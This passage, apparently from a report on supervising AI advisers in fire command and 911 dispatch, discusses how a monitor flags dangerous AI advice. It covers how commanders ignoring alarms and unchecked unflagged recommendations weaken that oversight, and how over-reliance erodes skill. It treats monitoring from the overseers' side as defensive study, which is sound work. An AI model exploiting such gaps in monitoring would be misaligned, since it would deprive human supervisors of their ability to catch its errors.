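As with the hot living room, a warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. With the first monitor, the commander should reject flagged advice if following dangerous advice is more than 5.5 times (49.5 / 9) as bad as rejecting sound advice. That is almost certainly true when the advice is to keep a crew above a possible basement fire, unless someone inside needs rescue.

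Getting commanders to keep heeding the monitor's alarms is difficult. If the adviser makes 20 recommendations at each fire, a commander will hear slightly more than one alarm per fire over 50 fires, but at least 41 of those fires will have only false alarms or none. If he starts dismissing half of all alarms without checking them, the monitor will still catch 90 per cent of the dangerous advice, but he and the monitor together will stop only 45 per cent. The designers should therefore use exercises to measure how much dangerous advice the commander and monitor stop together, and not rely on the monitor's score alone.

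They also need to check recommendations that the monitor doesn't flag. In this example, one dangerous recommendation is among the about 941 that raised no alarm. Checking a random 300 of these would have roughly a one in three chance of finding it. Even if the check found nothing, as many as seven dangerous recommendations could plausibly remain among the rest. Similarly, if supervisors in Long Beach reviewed only flagged calls, they would never see a bad call that the software had scored as good.

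### Relying on the AI too much

Supervision works only if people disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Research that Hou and colleagues cite suggests two reasons they might not. People who only monitor an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. People also follow an AI's suggestions more when they have had little time to look at the situation first. They judge the suggestions better when they have time afterwards, but a commander at a house fire often has no time before or after.

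The accuracy responders say they would accept is somewhat concerning. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about robots that describe a scene, for example by identifying victims and hazards. On average, responders would find the descriptions useful at 68 per cent accuracy and trust them at about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a description with four independent facts would be completely right only about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). One responder gave a better answer, that any accuracy would be acceptable as long as the system reported how reliable it was.

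The survey recorded what people said they would trust, not what they did, and most respondents already liked robots. Evidence from Seattle points slightly the other way, since dispatchers there kept using the nurse line at different rates after the prompts began. They cannot all have been following the software automatically, but nobody has published whether those who ignored it were right.

There is even less evidence about whether supervisors keep their skill. Nine of Hou and colleagues' 25 clinicians stressed the danger of over-reliance and lost skill, especially for less experienced staff. One paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Drawing on research outside emergency work, Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon warn that handing over too much thinking can erode expertise. These fears are reasonable, but neither study measured anyone's skill before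 and after working with an AI.

A fire service could measure fairly cheaply whether its commanders lose skill when they use the AI adviser. Before introducing the adviser, it would have them judge a set of recorded fires without help, because it couldn't measure their original skill later. It would then repeat the test with new recordings every six months. If it introduced the adviser at some stations a year before the others, it could tell a loss of skill caused by the AI from one caused by having fewer serious fires.

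Practice might prevent some of the loss of skill. Nashville's dispatchers train with a simulator, described in *Sim911*, in which a language model plays the caller. In a user study, 90 per cent of participants found it at least as effective as training led by people. Their opinion of the training doesn't show that practice preserves skill in someone whom an AI prompts all day.

Exercises can also give officers the experience of AI failure that they lack. Trainers could occasionally plant a wrong recommendation, such as advice to keep the hose on the kitchen, and record whether and how quickly the commander notices. The errors have to be rare, because a commander who expects one in every exercise will look harder than he does at work. The service would have to pool results across many officers, since a commander who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from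 about 44 to 97 per cent. After an exercise, the designers can use the critical decision method to interview the commander about when the advice first seemed wrong, and use the cues he reports to rewrite the last two rows of his rubric.
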